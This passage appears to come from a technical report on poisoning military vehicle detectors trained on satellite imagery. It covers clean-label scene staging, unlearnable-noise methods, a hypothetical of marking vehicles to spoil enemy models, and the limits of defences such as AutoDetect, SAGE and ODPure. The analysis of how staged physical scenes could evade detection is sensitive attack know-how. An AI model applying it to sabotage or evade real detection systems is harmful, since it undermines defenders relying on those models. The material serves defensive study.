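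We can therefore only infer how the clean-label results would change on overhead images. Small objects are harder to match to candidate boxes. A candidate box shifted 3 pixels across the width of a truck that measures 23 by 8 pixels has an IoU of 0.45 with the truck. It counts as background under a threshold of 0.5, even though it covers more than half the truck. The same shift on a truck of 230 by 80 pixels leaves an IoU of 0.93. A detector will probably be less confident about small vehicles, so a weak trigger might be enough to hide one, but there is also less room for the trigger.

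A staged scene could have opposite effects depending on whether the annotators draw upright or rotated boxes. An upright box around a truck parked at 45 degrees is about 22 pixels square, and the truck fills 38 percent of it. A panel beside the truck could fall inside that box, and the detector might learn it as part of a truck. DOTA's boxes can be rotated to fit the object, which would leave the same panel outside as background. The attacker doesn't know which kind of box the defender's annotators draw.

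Cutting large images into pieces changes the poison rate. A one-kilometre square at 30 centimetres per pixel yields roughly 45 to 125 pieces of the sizes the xView team used, and a staged depot 100 metres wide would appear in only a few of them. The cuts could also separate a vehicle from the panel meant to influence how the detector learns to recognise it.

The table compares the attacks by the access they need and the physical tests behind them.

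| Attack | Who controls the annotations | How the poison enters the training data | Test with real objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Honest annotators | Pasted squares | None |
| *Mirage* | Honest annotators | Computed points added to LiDAR files | None |
| *TransCAB* | Honest annotators, but a box is missing after shrinking | Edited files that hide a photographed T-shirt | 16 videos |
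| Ma and colleagues | Attacker | Photographs of a real T-shirt | 19 videos |
| BadDet | Attacker | Pasted trigger | Traffic signs, in the retest by Dunnett and colleagues |
| BadDet+ | Attacker, who also controls training | Pasted trigger | Traffic signs |
| *DETOUR* | Attacker, who also controls training | Pasted photographs of a real mug | None |
| *OOBA* | Attacker | Altered aerial training data | None known |
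| Scene-staging attacker | Honest annotators | Photographs of real objects | No published experiment |

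## Unlearnable imagery as a way to deny the enemy a usable model

A force may not mind which mistakes the enemy's model makes, as long as the model cannot recognise the force's vehicles. The nearest research is on unlearnable examples, which are correctly labelled pictures altered so that a model trained on them does badly on normal pictures. The idea comes from privacy protection, where people want to post photographs online without helping strangers train face recognisers. An army has a similar aim, with the advantage that it may own every vehicle of a certain type and so could mark nearly every example of a class before the enemy photographs it.

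### A pattern that is easier to learn than the object

Most patterns that fool a model raise its loss. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, did the reverse with error-minimising noise, which makes a picture so easy that training has almost nothing left to correct. Their program solves

min_θ E[ min_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with every pixel change in δ at most ε

where x is a picture, y its correct label, θ the weights of a surrogate model f, and E the average over the training pictures. Both minimisations lower the same loss, so researchers call this a min–min objective. For CIFAR-10, the program trains the surrogate for ten steps, adjusts the noise on the pictures to reduce the loss further, and repeats until the surrogate makes hardly any errors on the altered pictures.

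The noise can be different for every picture or the same for every picture of a class. With class-wide noise at 8/255 on all of CIFAR-10's training pictures, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch got 16 percent of normal test pictures right. With separate noise for each picture, it got 20 percent right. Clean training gave 95 percent, and guessing would give 10 percent.

The reason is the same 1 − p rule that made correctly labelled triggers so weak. Once an easy pattern has brought p close to 1, the model learns little from the picture about the object in it.

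Suppose a model must tell trucks from sheds using the scoring rule from the container example. In this invented case, shape is a weak clue, with a value of 0.2 for trucks and −0.2 for sheds. The pattern feature is 1 where the pattern is present and −1 where it is absent. Training starts with both weights at zero and stops when the model gives every training label a probability of 99 percent.

| Training pictures | Shape weight | Pattern weight | Probability of "truck" for a truck without the pattern |
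|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern anywhere | 23 | 0 | 99% |
| Pattern on every truck | 0.9 | 4.4 | 1.4% |

In the second row, the model classifies all its training pictures correctly after learning almost nothing about shape.

Random noise can also make images unlearnable. When Huang and colleagues added the same random pattern to every picture of a class, the model stopped learning the objects, but only after about 15 passes through the data, whereas computed noise worked from the start. A developer who stopped training early could therefore avoid most of the damage from random noise.

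### Noise that raises the error

Error-maximising poisons use the opposite objective, max–min. The program picks changes that keep the training loss high however well the defender trains. The attacker hopes that a model that can't fit its training data won't learn much from it. Huang and colleagues found that noise of this kind, computed separately for each picture, barely hurt the model.

A targeted version works better. According to *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (2024), Fowl and colleagues used targeted adversarial examples as poisons in 2021. They altered each picture until a trained model took it for a chosen wrong class, but kept the correct label. If every truck picture carries faint features of a ship, for instance, a new model may learn to recognise trucks by those features, which real trucks don't have. In a later comparison, models trained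 on these poisons reached 31 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 18 percent with error-minimising noise.

### How little clean data it takes to recover

Both kinds of poison normally cover the whole training set. Huang and colleagues also applied class-wide noise to a random part of it and compared the result with training on the clean part alone.

| Share of pictures with noise | Accuracy, trained on all pictures | Accuracy, trained on the clean part alone |
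|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| 40% | 93.0% | 92.6% |
| 60% | 91.1% | 89.8% |
| 80% | 87.2% | 84.3% |
| 100% | 16.4% | – |

The noisy pictures add almost nothing, but they do no harm to what the model learns from the clean ones. The truck example shows why. A model that relies on the pattern gives a clean truck only a 1.4 percent probability of being a truck, so that picture pushes the weights about 100 times as hard as a truck with the pattern. If one truck in ten is clean, the clean trucks together push about 11 times as hard as the rest.

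Covering one whole class is more effective. When Huang and colleagues added class-wide noise to every bird picture and left the other nine classes clean, the model misclassified almost all normal bird pictures but still recognised the other classes. They did the same for 50 people in a face dataset of 10,575 people. The trained model identified 16 percent of normal photographs of those 50 people and 86 percent of photographs of the other people.

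That face model could still be used to tell fairly well whether two photographs of the 50 people showed the same person, because training on the other 10,525 people had given it features that work for any face. An enemy with one clean photograph of a vehicle might use a model's features in the same way, by searching for close matches.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, tried to make partial coverage work. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier,

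β = E[ 1 − max_c p(c | x) ]

where p(c | x) is the probability that a picture x belongs to class c. If 90 percent of the pictures with certain features show trucks, even a perfect classifier errs on 10 percent of them. If altered shed pictures move into that region until only 60 percent show trucks, it errs on 40 percent. The program estimates these probabilities from the labels of pictures with similar features, then changes pixels by up to 8/255 to raise the estimated error.

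With half of CIFAR-10 altered, accuracy fell to 69.7 percent. Training on the clean half alone gave 91.2 percent, and adding error-minimising examples to it gave 92.5 percent. So these poisons damage a model even when it also has plenty of clean data. With every picture altered, however, they left accuracy at 28 percent, a smaller drop than the older noise caused.

The word "provably" in the title refers only to a proof that, with small enough steps, the program never lowers its own estimate of the Bayes error on the altered pictures. The proof sets no limit on how accurate a trained model can be on normal pictures, and for photographs the estimate depends on the features of one chosen network.

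### When the model already knows what a truck looks like

All these results come from models trained from scratch, but developers usually start from a pretrained backbone. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the noise still works on a pretrained model. They fine-tuned all layers of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on altered CIFAR-10 pictures. The table shows accuracy on unaltered test pictures and lists the older methods by abbreviation.

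| Noise on the training pictures | Trained from scratch | Fine-tuned from ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.1% |
| Error-minimising noise | 16.4% | 61.8% |
| TUE | 10.7% | 82.7% |
| REM | 15.2% | 74.5% |
| LSP | 13.5% | 54.2% |
| GUE | 13.3% | 23.2% |
| 14A | 41.3% | 65.7% |
| BAIT | 10.2% | 14.4% |

Five of the six older methods lost most of their effect. When the team replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time, the noise gradually regained its effect. A pretrained model already has features that separate the classes, so the noise is no longer much easier to learn than the object. In the truck example, if the value of the shape feature rises from 0.2 to 2, a model trained only on patterned trucks gives an unpatterned truck a 94 percent probability of being a truck.

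Their own method, BAIT, pits the noise against the object. Let xᵢ be a picture of class i, and δᵢ and δⱼ the noise patterns for classes i and j. The program solves

min_δ L(f_θ(xᵢ + δⱼ), j), for j ≠ i

where θ comes from minimising L(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), i).

The second line is the inner level, which simulates the defender training on trucks that carry the truck noise and the label "truck". At the outer level, the program adds the shed noise to a picture of a truck and adjusts that noise until the model classifies the picture as "shed". The noise must therefore be strong enough to override what the model has learned about trucks. Only the attacker's program uses the wrong labels, so trucks in the finished training set carry truck noise and their true label.

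In each round, the program copies a pretrained surrogate, trains the copy for one step, updates the noise using the copy, and then trains the surrogate itself. The wrong class j gets harder as the search goes on, starting as the class the model most easily confuses with the true one, then becoming a random class, and finally the least similar class. Accuracy was 23.7 percent with only the first stage, 20.6 percent with the first two, and 14.4 percent with all three.

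BAIT reduced accuracy to between 14 and 22 percent on four pretrained networks when the attacker built the noise on the same network. Li and colleagues also rebuilt three of the older methods with a pretrained surrogate, but accuracy was still 56 to 83 percent, so the change of objective matters more than the choice of surrogate. The clean model's 84.1 percent is low for CIFAR-10, where ordinary training from scratch reaches about 95 percent, so a defender who fine-tuned more thoroughly might get different results.

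BAIT also fails when some of the training pictures are clean. With 90 percent of the training set altered, accuracy was 71.9 percent, slightly better than the 67.6 percent from training on the clean tenth alone. The method transferred unevenly to segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel. Noise made for CIFAR-10 cut the overlap between predicted and true areas from 81 to 40 percent for aeroplanes, but raised it from 36 to 49 percent for bicycles.

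Defenders can also freeze part of the backbone. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) froze different blocks of a pretrained ResNet-18, which has four, and found that freezing the early ones protected the model best. With the first two blocks frozen, accuracy after training on error-minimising noise was 65 percent, compared with 18 percent for a model trained from scratch. For another method it was 79 percent, compared with 91 percent for a model trained on clean pictures. When the last two blocks were frozen instead, accuracy was 43 percent for error-minimising noise and 12 percent for the other method.

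The team's explanation is that early pretrained layers respond mainly to the broad shapes and shading of natural pictures, while most unlearnable noise is fine-grained. In the early blocks, the features of clean and noisy pictures were more than 98 percent similar, so little of the noise reached the layers that were still learning. Noise built on the defender's exact pretrained weights cut accuracy to 28 percent, but with other weights accuracy was at least 45 percent. Here too, a force would benefit if the defender used a public backbone.

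Wang, Ni and colleagues also designed noise whose early-layer features resemble those of ordinary pictures. A model with an ImageNet backbone and frozen early layers reached 33 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained on images with this noise, compared with 47 to 67 percent for seven older methods, which did not include BAIT. With a backbone whose early layers had extra training in recognising objects, accuracy under the new noise was 47 percent.

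### What compression, filtering and adversarial training undo

A defender can also clean the pictures or change the training. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 kinds of noise under seven defences, using a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy on normal pictures for four of them. Adversarial training uses pictures that a program keeps altering to cause errors, so that the model stops relying on faint patterns. Purification uses an image-generating model to redraw each picture without its noise.

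| Noise | No defence | Greyscale | JPEG compression | Adversarial training | Purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 18% | 89% | 79% | 70% | 82% |
| Error-maximising, targeted | 31% | 21% | 81% | 83% | 86% |
| One altered pixel per picture | 25% | 27% | 81% | 40% | 61% |
| DUNE, the team's own | 13% | 10% | 29% | 25% | 57% |

JPEG compression, which needs the least computation of these defences after greyscale, restored accuracy to about 80 percent against 11 of the 12 older methods. Routine processing of reconnaissance images would probably remove much of this noise too, even if nobody suspected poisoning.

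Other defences change how the model learns. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* (2023) introduces a training schedule that gradually slows learning from the early layers to the deep ones. This schedule broke every leading method of the time. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023) trains a simple linear model to pick up class-wide noise, then removes that noise from the pictures. In the 2026 comparison, this defence raised accuracy on one older method from 23 to 90 percent but had no effect on DUNE. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) offers what its authors believe were the first methods for detecting such data.

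The newest noise is harder to remove. BAIT kept accuracy below 30 percent under JPEG compression until the quality setting fell to 10 out of 100, which visibly damaged the pictures. DUNE resists removal partly because, besides adding fine noise, it shifts the red, green and blue values of every picture in a class by the same amounts. With the colour shift alone, accuracy was 21 percent without a defence, 32 percent after JPEG compression and 64 percent after conversion to greyscale. Evening out the colours of each picture and then compressing it raised accuracy on the full DUNE set to 68 percent.

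### If an army marked all its vehicles

A physical version would put the same visible mark on every vehicle of a type. An analyst would still label the vehicles correctly, but the model might learn the mark instead of the vehicle. The truck example doesn't depend on how the pattern got into the picture, and the random speckle suggests that an arbitrary mark could work. The rest of the argument is inferred from digital tests.

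An army can alter more of the relevant photographs than a civilian can. A civilian can protect the photographs they post but not the ones that friends or security cameras take, while a mark on a vehicle appears in everyone's photographs of it. Older pictures, exported vehicles and other armies with the same model would still supply clean examples. The number of clean examples probably matters more than their share of the data. Ten percent of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 pictures, enough to train a decent model. In a class as rare as xView's trucks carrying liquid, ten percent is only about 15 pictures, and a model trained on those alone might be poor.

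The mark must also be large. Huang and colleagues limited class-wide noise to a randomly placed square in each picture. A square covering a quarter of the picture left accuracy at 19 percent, but one covering a sixteenth left it at 87 percent. These squares were faint, so bold paint might need less area. Colour seems the most promising mark, because a camera that loses fine texture still records the tint of a roof, and DUNE's colour shift survived compression. However, DUNE tints the whole picture and gives every class its own tint, while an army could paint only its own vehicles.

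A pretrained backbone would make the mark less effective because it would already have good features for trucks in general, though its frozen early layers might not filter out a painted roof as they filter out faint noise. Those features would help less in distinguishing two similar types of truck when each covers only a couple of dozen pixels. A mark is therefore more likely to make a model confuse one type of truck with another than to make it miss trucks altogether.

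The biggest obstacle is that the method works only if the mark is missing when the enemy uses the model. While the mark is present, it makes the vehicles easier to recognise, so an army that marked its trucks would give the enemy a reliable way to find them until it removed the marks. Huang and colleagues saw the digital equivalent when they added one class's noise to normal pictures of other classes. The model usually assigned those pictures to the class the noise belonged to if at least 80 percent of its training set had carried class-wide noise.

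The force that marked its vehicles would then have to repaint every one after the enemy had finished training and before the enemy relied on the model, without knowing either date. The enemy's own tests might give no warning, since photographs held back for testing would come from the same period and show the same marks. But the advantage could be brief, because the first correctly labelled photographs of repainted vehicles would be the clean, high-error examples that restore a model. The effect would last until the enemy could collect enough of them, retrain and get the new model approved.

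### Tests in the physical world

Nobody appears to have published a physical test of unlearnable imagery, in which researchers mark real objects, photograph them, train a model on the photographs and then remove the marks. In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) list nearly 50 unlearnable methods and record no physical deployment of any. They do record physical versions of some methods for evading face recognition, including printed glasses and a T-shirt. Across all the kinds of protection they cover, they found little evidence from outside controlled benchmarks.

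Physical evasion has advanced much further. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports printed clothing that fooled an undefended person detector 96 percent of the time in the real world, and nine defended ones at least 64 percent of the time. The team computed the clothing to fool already trained detectors and did not train a detector on people wearing it. A detector trained on correctly labelled pictures of those people might learn to find the clothes.

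## What the defender's selection, training and screening do to staged poison

A photograph of a staged scene has to get through the defender's ordinary data handling before it can affect a model, and perhaps also through software that searches for poison. Ordinary handling would probably discard or dilute many staged photographs without anyone suspecting them. Screening software would probably miss most of the rest, because researchers built it mainly to find edited files and false labels.

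### Choosing and checking the images

Selection can remove a staged scene. The xView team kept only areas with objects it wanted, so it would have dropped a scene that had none. Some developers instead choose the pictures their current model handles worst, which could favour odd-looking scenes. No published study seems to have measured either effect on staged poison.

Removing near-duplicate images would probably hinder an attacker who stages one scene and leaves it in place. Twenty passes over the same depot produce twenty similar pictures, and the defender might keep only one or two. The attacker could stage many different scenes instead, but variation tends to weaken a trigger. This is also an inference.

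Analysts who review the data do not remove most staged poison, because its labels are correct. An analyst who knows the depot might notice that a red container appeared beside every shed in the same month, but an annotator who sees one square at a time would probably miss the pattern.

### Training and testing the model

Cropping can cut a container out of the picture, but other routine changes probably do little to a large object. Wenger and colleagues flipped their training photographs, rotated them by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to a tenth of their width or height, and their sunglasses and bandanas still worked as triggers. Those photographs had false labels, so the result shows that an object can still work after these changes, but not that it would affect a model when the labels are true.

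Mixing in other sources dilutes the poison, though not always enough to stop it. Wenger and colleagues combined photographs of their ten volunteers with a collection covering 65 public figures. They put triggers in a quarter of the volunteers' photographs and falsely labelled those as one of the public figures. Five of the six accessories used as triggers still succeeded at least 85 percent of the time, and the sixth, white tape, succeeded 68 percent of the time. Pictures of unrelated classes therefore offer limited protection. Correctly labelled trucks beside containers should help much more, because they contradict the link the attacker wants the model to learn.

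As with marked vehicles, held-out tests can miss the fault if a random split puts sheds with containers in both the training and test sets. Testing on depots that supplied no training pictures would be more likely to expose it, especially if some had trucks parked beside containers.

Accidental errors may also reveal a backdoor. Dao and colleagues used computed pixel changes to plant one meant to make a model mistake one volunteer in a false beard for another. Objects resembling the beard also fooled the model 51 percent of the time when that volunteer wore them. When other people wore the beard, the model mistook them for the target 12.5 percent of the time. Containers are much more common around military vehicles than false beards are in offices, so a container backdoor might cause errors on ordinary test pictures.

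Retraining on a growing archive dilutes staged photographs but does not remove them. Fine-tuning an existing model on new, clean pictures may not remove the fault that poisoning caused, as Cheng and colleagues found with their noise squares.

### TNO's experiment with military vehicles

In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at TNO (2025) studied poisoning as a threat to military detectors. They considered invisible pixel noise unrealistic because armed forces protect their data and cameras with strict cybersecurity. They also expected testers to notice if a model failed on a whole class even without a trigger. They thought a visible patch was more practical because an enemy could attach one to a tank or building it expected the defender to photograph.

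That scenario is close to staging, but in the experiment the team pasted the patches into image files and changed the labels. This requires the kind of access that the team rules out when it argues against pixel noise. Such access is more plausible for public datasets and pretrained models, which the team says are spreading into military work.

Few military images are public, so the team built a collection, MilCivVeh, from online sources. It has 1,456 images and 2,438 marked objects in three classes: civilian cars, military trucks and military tanks. Most images show fairly large vehicles seen from the ground. The results are therefore a first indication for military vehicles and provide little evidence about satellite images.

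The team adapted BadDet's global misclassification attack, in which a patch anywhere in a picture is meant to make the detector assign one chosen class to every object. It blended a colourful square into the top-left corner of some training pictures at 80 percent strength and relabelled the objects in them as military trucks. It then fine-tuned two pretrained detectors. The ranges below cover nine patch sizes, from 10 to 50 pixels wide. The F1 score combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are right.

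| Detector | Share of training pictures poisoned | Attack success rate | F1 score on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0% | – | 94% |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17–29% | 77–86% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35–52% | 62–75% |
| YOLOv10 | 0% | – | 95% |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5–10% | 88–92% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17–39% | 80–86% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37–50% | 65–77% |

With 30 percent of the pictures poisoned, the original BadDet attack had reached success rates of 48.5 percent on COCO and 75.7 percent on VOC2007, another collection of everyday photographs. Even the modest success rates on the military pictures may overstate the patch's effect, because in many cases the poisoned detectors called objects trucks at least as often in clean pictures as in patched ones. Liezenga and colleagues concluded that the false labels, rather than the patch, seemed to cause the errors. They also found no clear relation between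 patch size and success, so an attacker would need trial and error on a model it cannot access.

An attacker who stages scenes has a harder task, because honest annotators would remove the false labels that apparently caused most of the damage. The result does not rule out other attacks with true labels, such as Cheng and colleagues' noise squares. Liezenga and colleagues warn that clean-label attacks would be much more dangerous if someone adapted them to object detection, because they need fewer poisoned pictures and are harder to spot.

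### Finding patches by rebuilding the picture

The team's defence, also called AutoDetect, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. A network that has learned from ordinary photographs should rebuild a strange patch badly. The program measures the error at every pixel, averages it over every 25-by-25-pixel window and takes the highest average, q_max. It flags the picture if

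F(q_max) > t

where F(q_max) is the share of windows in clean pictures that would have a lower error, estimated by fitting a normal curve. The team recommends setting t to at least 0.95.

The autoencoder was trained only on COCO, and the program needed just 99 clean military pictures to set the normal level of error. The table compares this method with others by the chance that a poisoned picture gets a more suspicious score than a clean one, which would be 0.5 for random guessing.

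| Method | COCO | MilCivVeh | VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.965 | 0.941 | 0.970 |
| PAD, which locates and removes patches | 0.633 | 0.902 | 0.725 |
| PaDiM, from factory inspection | 0.637 | 0.538 | 0.555 |
| TRACE, which tests a trained detector | 0.924 | – | 0.939 |

The TRACE figures come from its developers' paper. Three more factory-inspection methods did no better than guessing on COCO, probably because they are designed for almost identical pictures of one product.

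AutoDetect has trouble with small patches. With the standard window, its score fell to 0.80 for patches 20 pixels wide and about 0.5 for patches 10 pixels wide. Shrinking the window to 10 pixels raised the score for the 10-pixel patches only to 0.63. Of the patch designs, a high-contrast chessboard was the easiest to find and a picture of a banana was the hardest.

The banana result is discouraging for detecting staged scenes. The method relies on a patch looking unlike anything in ordinary photographs, but a shipping container is an ordinary object. A network that reconstructs images of trucks and sheds well will probably reconstruct a container well too. Printed patterns computed to mislead a model might stand out more, if the camera captured enough of their detail. Liezenga and colleagues did not test patches placed in real scenes or check whether removing the flagged pictures would stop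 the attack.

Staged photographs would also be much rarer than the poison in these tests, where half the pictures had a patch. Suppose a detector judges 95 percent of both clean and poisoned pictures correctly, and 150 of 150,000 training pictures show staged scenes. It would flag about 143 staged pictures and 7,500 clean ones. An analyst would have to check all the flagged pictures, and the staged ones would still have correct labels.

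### Looking for poison in a model's features

Other methods examine how a trained model represents its training pictures. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, train a model on all the data, including any poison, and then take one class at a time. They compute the features of every picture in the class, subtract the average, and find the direction v in which the features vary most. Each picture gets the score

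sᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

where R(xᵢ) stands for its features and R̄ for the class average. The defender removes the pictures with the highest scores and trains a new model from scratch.

The method assumes that the poisoned pictures form a separate group. If μ_D and μ_W are the average features of the clean and poisoned pictures, and r is the poisoned share of the class, the proof requires

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/r

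where σ² is the most that either group varies in any direction. If a tenth of the class is poisoned, the averages must be about 7.7 standard deviations apart. At 1 percent, they must be about 24.5 apart. The method can work with smaller gaps, but the proof no longer applies.

In the original tests, the poisons were pictures of one class with a small mark and another class's label, such as planes labelled "bird". That is an obvious reason for the poisons to separate from the correctly labelled pictures. Later results vary a lot.

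| Test | Poisoned pictures | Labels | Share of poison found | Attack after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues | Pasted marks | False | Often all | Almost gone |
| Wenger and colleagues | Photographs of real accessories | False | 41–45% | Weakened by less than 2% |
| Saha and colleagues | Computed pixel changes | True | None for most pairs of classes | Not reported |
| Dao and colleagues | Computed pixel changes | True | 97% | 0% success |

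Saha and colleagues even told the program which class was poisoned and let it flag 135 of the 800 pictures, although only 100 were poisons. Dao and colleagues got better results, but tested only one pair of people and lost about a fifth of the clean pictures. None of these tests combined real objects with true labels, as staging does.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) takes a related approach, sorting the last hidden layer's outputs for each class into two clusters and checking whether one looks like poison. The method assumes that the model gives clean and poisoned pictures the same label from different features. For example, the model classifies a clean shed by its shed features, but a truck mislabelled as a shed by its truck features together with the trigger. A staged shed beside a container still has shed features, so much of this difference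 disappears.

Wenger and colleagues found that real objects make poison hard to screen out even when the labels are false. Activation clustering caught between 41 and 54 percent of their poisoned photographs, depending on the accessory, and wrongly flagged 58 to 74 percent of the clean ones. Photographs with and without the accessories activated many of the same neurons. The team suggests that the model already has features for real objects because similar objects appear in clean pictures.

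Removing most of the poison may not stop the attack. In the test by Dao and colleagues, activation clustering removed 62 percent of the poisons, and a more elaborate statistical method called SPECTRE removed 73 percent. The attack still succeeded 99.7 percent of the time after either defense. The team thinks a small subset of the poisons causes most of the effect.

### Searching from known poisons

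SAGE, which Han and colleagues published in October 2026, starts from a few pictures that an expert has already judged to be poisoned or clean. A network trained on a separate image collection computes features for these and for the rest of the training set. Each unverified picture i then gets an estimated probability of being poison,

ĝᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ·sim(i, j)) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ·sim(i, j))

where sim(i, j) measures how similar its features are to those of verified picture j, gⱼ is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a clean picture, and τ controls how much the closest matches count. SAGE removes pictures that score 0.5 or more.

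The standard test used two verified poisons and 20 verified clean pictures. In a made-up example with τ = 13, a picture has a similarity of 0.6 to every clean example. If its similarity to both poisons is 0.9, it scores 0.83 and SAGE removes it. If its similarity to both poisons is 0.7, it scores 0.27 and SAGE keeps it. Poisons that differ from one another could therefore escape removal, which Han and colleagues recognise as a basic weakness.

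On CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisons on average in every test of feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching. It removed no more than 2 percent of the training set and held attack success to 5 percent or less. The fall in attack success is harder to interpret for gradient matching, because some other difference in training may have affected both accuracy and attack success. At a budget of 16/255, a rival method, Deep k-NN, removed only about 225 of 50,000 pictures, which should hardly affect accuracy, yet the model's ordinary accuracy fell from 95 to 90 percent.

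The team also tested four backdoors in which a tenth of the pictures in one class carried a trigger and kept their true label. Three used Wicked Oddities, a method for choosing which pictures to put a fixed trigger on.

| Backdoor | No defence | SAGE | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus, a computed pattern | 91% | 13% | 4% | 12% |
| Wicked Oddities, stamped patch | 90% | 27% | 89% | 90% |
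| Wicked Oddities, blended picture | 94% | 46% | 94% | 56% |
| Wicked Oddities, faint stripes | 94% | 34% | 94% | 76% |

The stamped patch is the most relevant to staging. Ordinary triggers usually work poorly when the labels are true, but choosing the right pictures apparently overcame this without a special pattern computed for each one. A force might likewise put containers only beside sheds that are hard to recognise from above, though it would have to guess which sheds were hard for the enemy's model. Activation clustering and SPECTRE barely weakened this attack. The patch was digital, so nobody knows whether a real object would work as well.

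SAGE needs a confirmed poison, which a defender facing staged scenes may never have. An expert can examine a file for computed noise, but a genuine photograph of a shed and a container contains no manipulation to find. Confirmation would have to come from elsewhere, such as an intercepted order to move the containers. SAGE could then search for similar scenes, but it might also remove many unstaged photographs of sheds with containers. Han and colleagues also warn that SAGE's features may work less well on pictures unlike everyday photographs.

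### Cleaning pictures when the model is in use

*ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove the trigger from each new picture before the detector uses it, and leaves the training set unchanged. It makes 45 damaged copies of the picture with noise, blur, artificial fog and other effects. An image-generating model repairs each copy, the detector searches all the repaired copies, and the program keeps only objects that at least ten matching detections support.

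The method assumes that a trigger is fragile and unnatural, so damage and repair will destroy it while real objects survive. The team tested this with three triggers. The table shows attack success on COCO with a YOLO detector before and after cleaning.

| Aim of the attack | Chessboard | Poké Ball sticker | Plain white square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give objects the wrong class | 94.6% → 1.5% | 95.4% → 31.1% | 95.0% → 62.3% |
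| Make objects disappear | 99.9% → 25.4% | 99.5% → 26.2% | 96.1% → 56.4% |
| Report objects that are not there | 99.8% → 0% | 99.8% → 29.2% | 88.2% → 57.0% |

The white square survived best because it has no fine detail to destroy, and the repair model may treat it as part of the scene. A container seen from above is also a plain rectangle, so ODPure would probably leave it in the picture. The repair step could also alter a truck that is only a couple of dozen pixels long, but the team did not test this. ODPure takes about 15 seconds per picture on one graphics processor. The team also suggests using it to clean datasets, and at that speed 150,000 pictures would take about 26 days.

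### When the trigger is an ordinary feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) explain why better statistics alone cannot solve this problem. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and kept the label "cat". The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to other pictures. Nothing in the data distinguishes this from a collection whose cats happened to wear hats. Some triggers arise without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can make a model predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers can make a CIFAR-10 model predict "deer".

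They conclude that every defence must assume something about the clean data or the attack. Some assume that the trigger is small, though a container can be large. Others assume that poison makes the model worse on clean pictures, but correctly labelled sheds may well make it better. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), activation clustering could not separate pictures that exploited naturally occurring backdoors from clean ones, which supports the general argument. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) also warns that physical triggers break the assumptions of most existing defences.

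Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let g(k) be how well models do, on average, on pictures with a certain feature when k training pictures have it. The strength of the feature is

g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example helps. Their program flags the pictures that carry the strongest feature. This suits staging better than a search for tampering, because it depends on what the pictures do to the model. But a container beside a correctly labelled shed may be a weak feature, and the program might then remove valuable pictures of a rare vehicle instead.

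Some defences work without identifying the poison. Khaddaj and colleagues describe a method by Levine and Feizi that combines several models so that changing a fixed number of training pictures cannot alter the final answer. The guarantee should also apply to staged photographs, since it does not depend on what the changed pictures show. However, it covers only a limited number of pictures if the defender also wants good accuracy.

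### What an authentic file proves

Provenance checks show where a file came from and whether anyone has changed it. A defender might use digital signatures and access records to show that a picture came from its own satellite and that its own analyst wrote the label. Such checks can stop someone from adding computed noise, deleting a box or replacing a file. They don't stop staging, because the satellite did photograph the container.

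Provenance records can still limit the damage. If the defender later learns that a depot was staged, the records show which pictures came from it and which models used them. The defender could also cap the number of training pictures from any one site, or reserve whole sites for testing. These uses are inferred from what the records contain, and no published experiment seems to have tried them against staged poison.

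### Other sensors and other surroundings

Comparing optical, infrared and radar images could expose some kinds of staging. Ordinary paint hardly changes a radar image, and an empty dummy truck lacks the heat of a running engine. But a real container beside a real shed would look genuine to all three sensors. If the attacker left the container there long enough, it could enter the training data for all three models.

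Separate models might still make different mistakes. A model trained on optical images could learn to rely on the container's red paint, which doesn't show up in radar images. If the two models classified a vehicle differently, the defender could send the images to an analyst. The attacker could respond by relying on shape and position instead of colour. Radar and optical satellites also rarely image a place at the same moment, so some differences would have nothing to do with poisoning. This defence does not seem to have been tested on staged poison.

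The defender could deal more directly with a false link by varying the surroundings, collecting or creating correctly labelled pictures of trucks beside containers and of sheds without them. The 1 − p rule, which makes staging difficult, helps the defender here. Suppose a poisoned model gives a truck beside a container a 10 percent probability of being a truck. One correctly labelled picture of that scene pushes the container's weight back with a force of 0.9. A shed that the model already recognises with 99 percent confidence pushes it the other way with a force of 0.01, so one counterexample initially offsets 90 such sheds.

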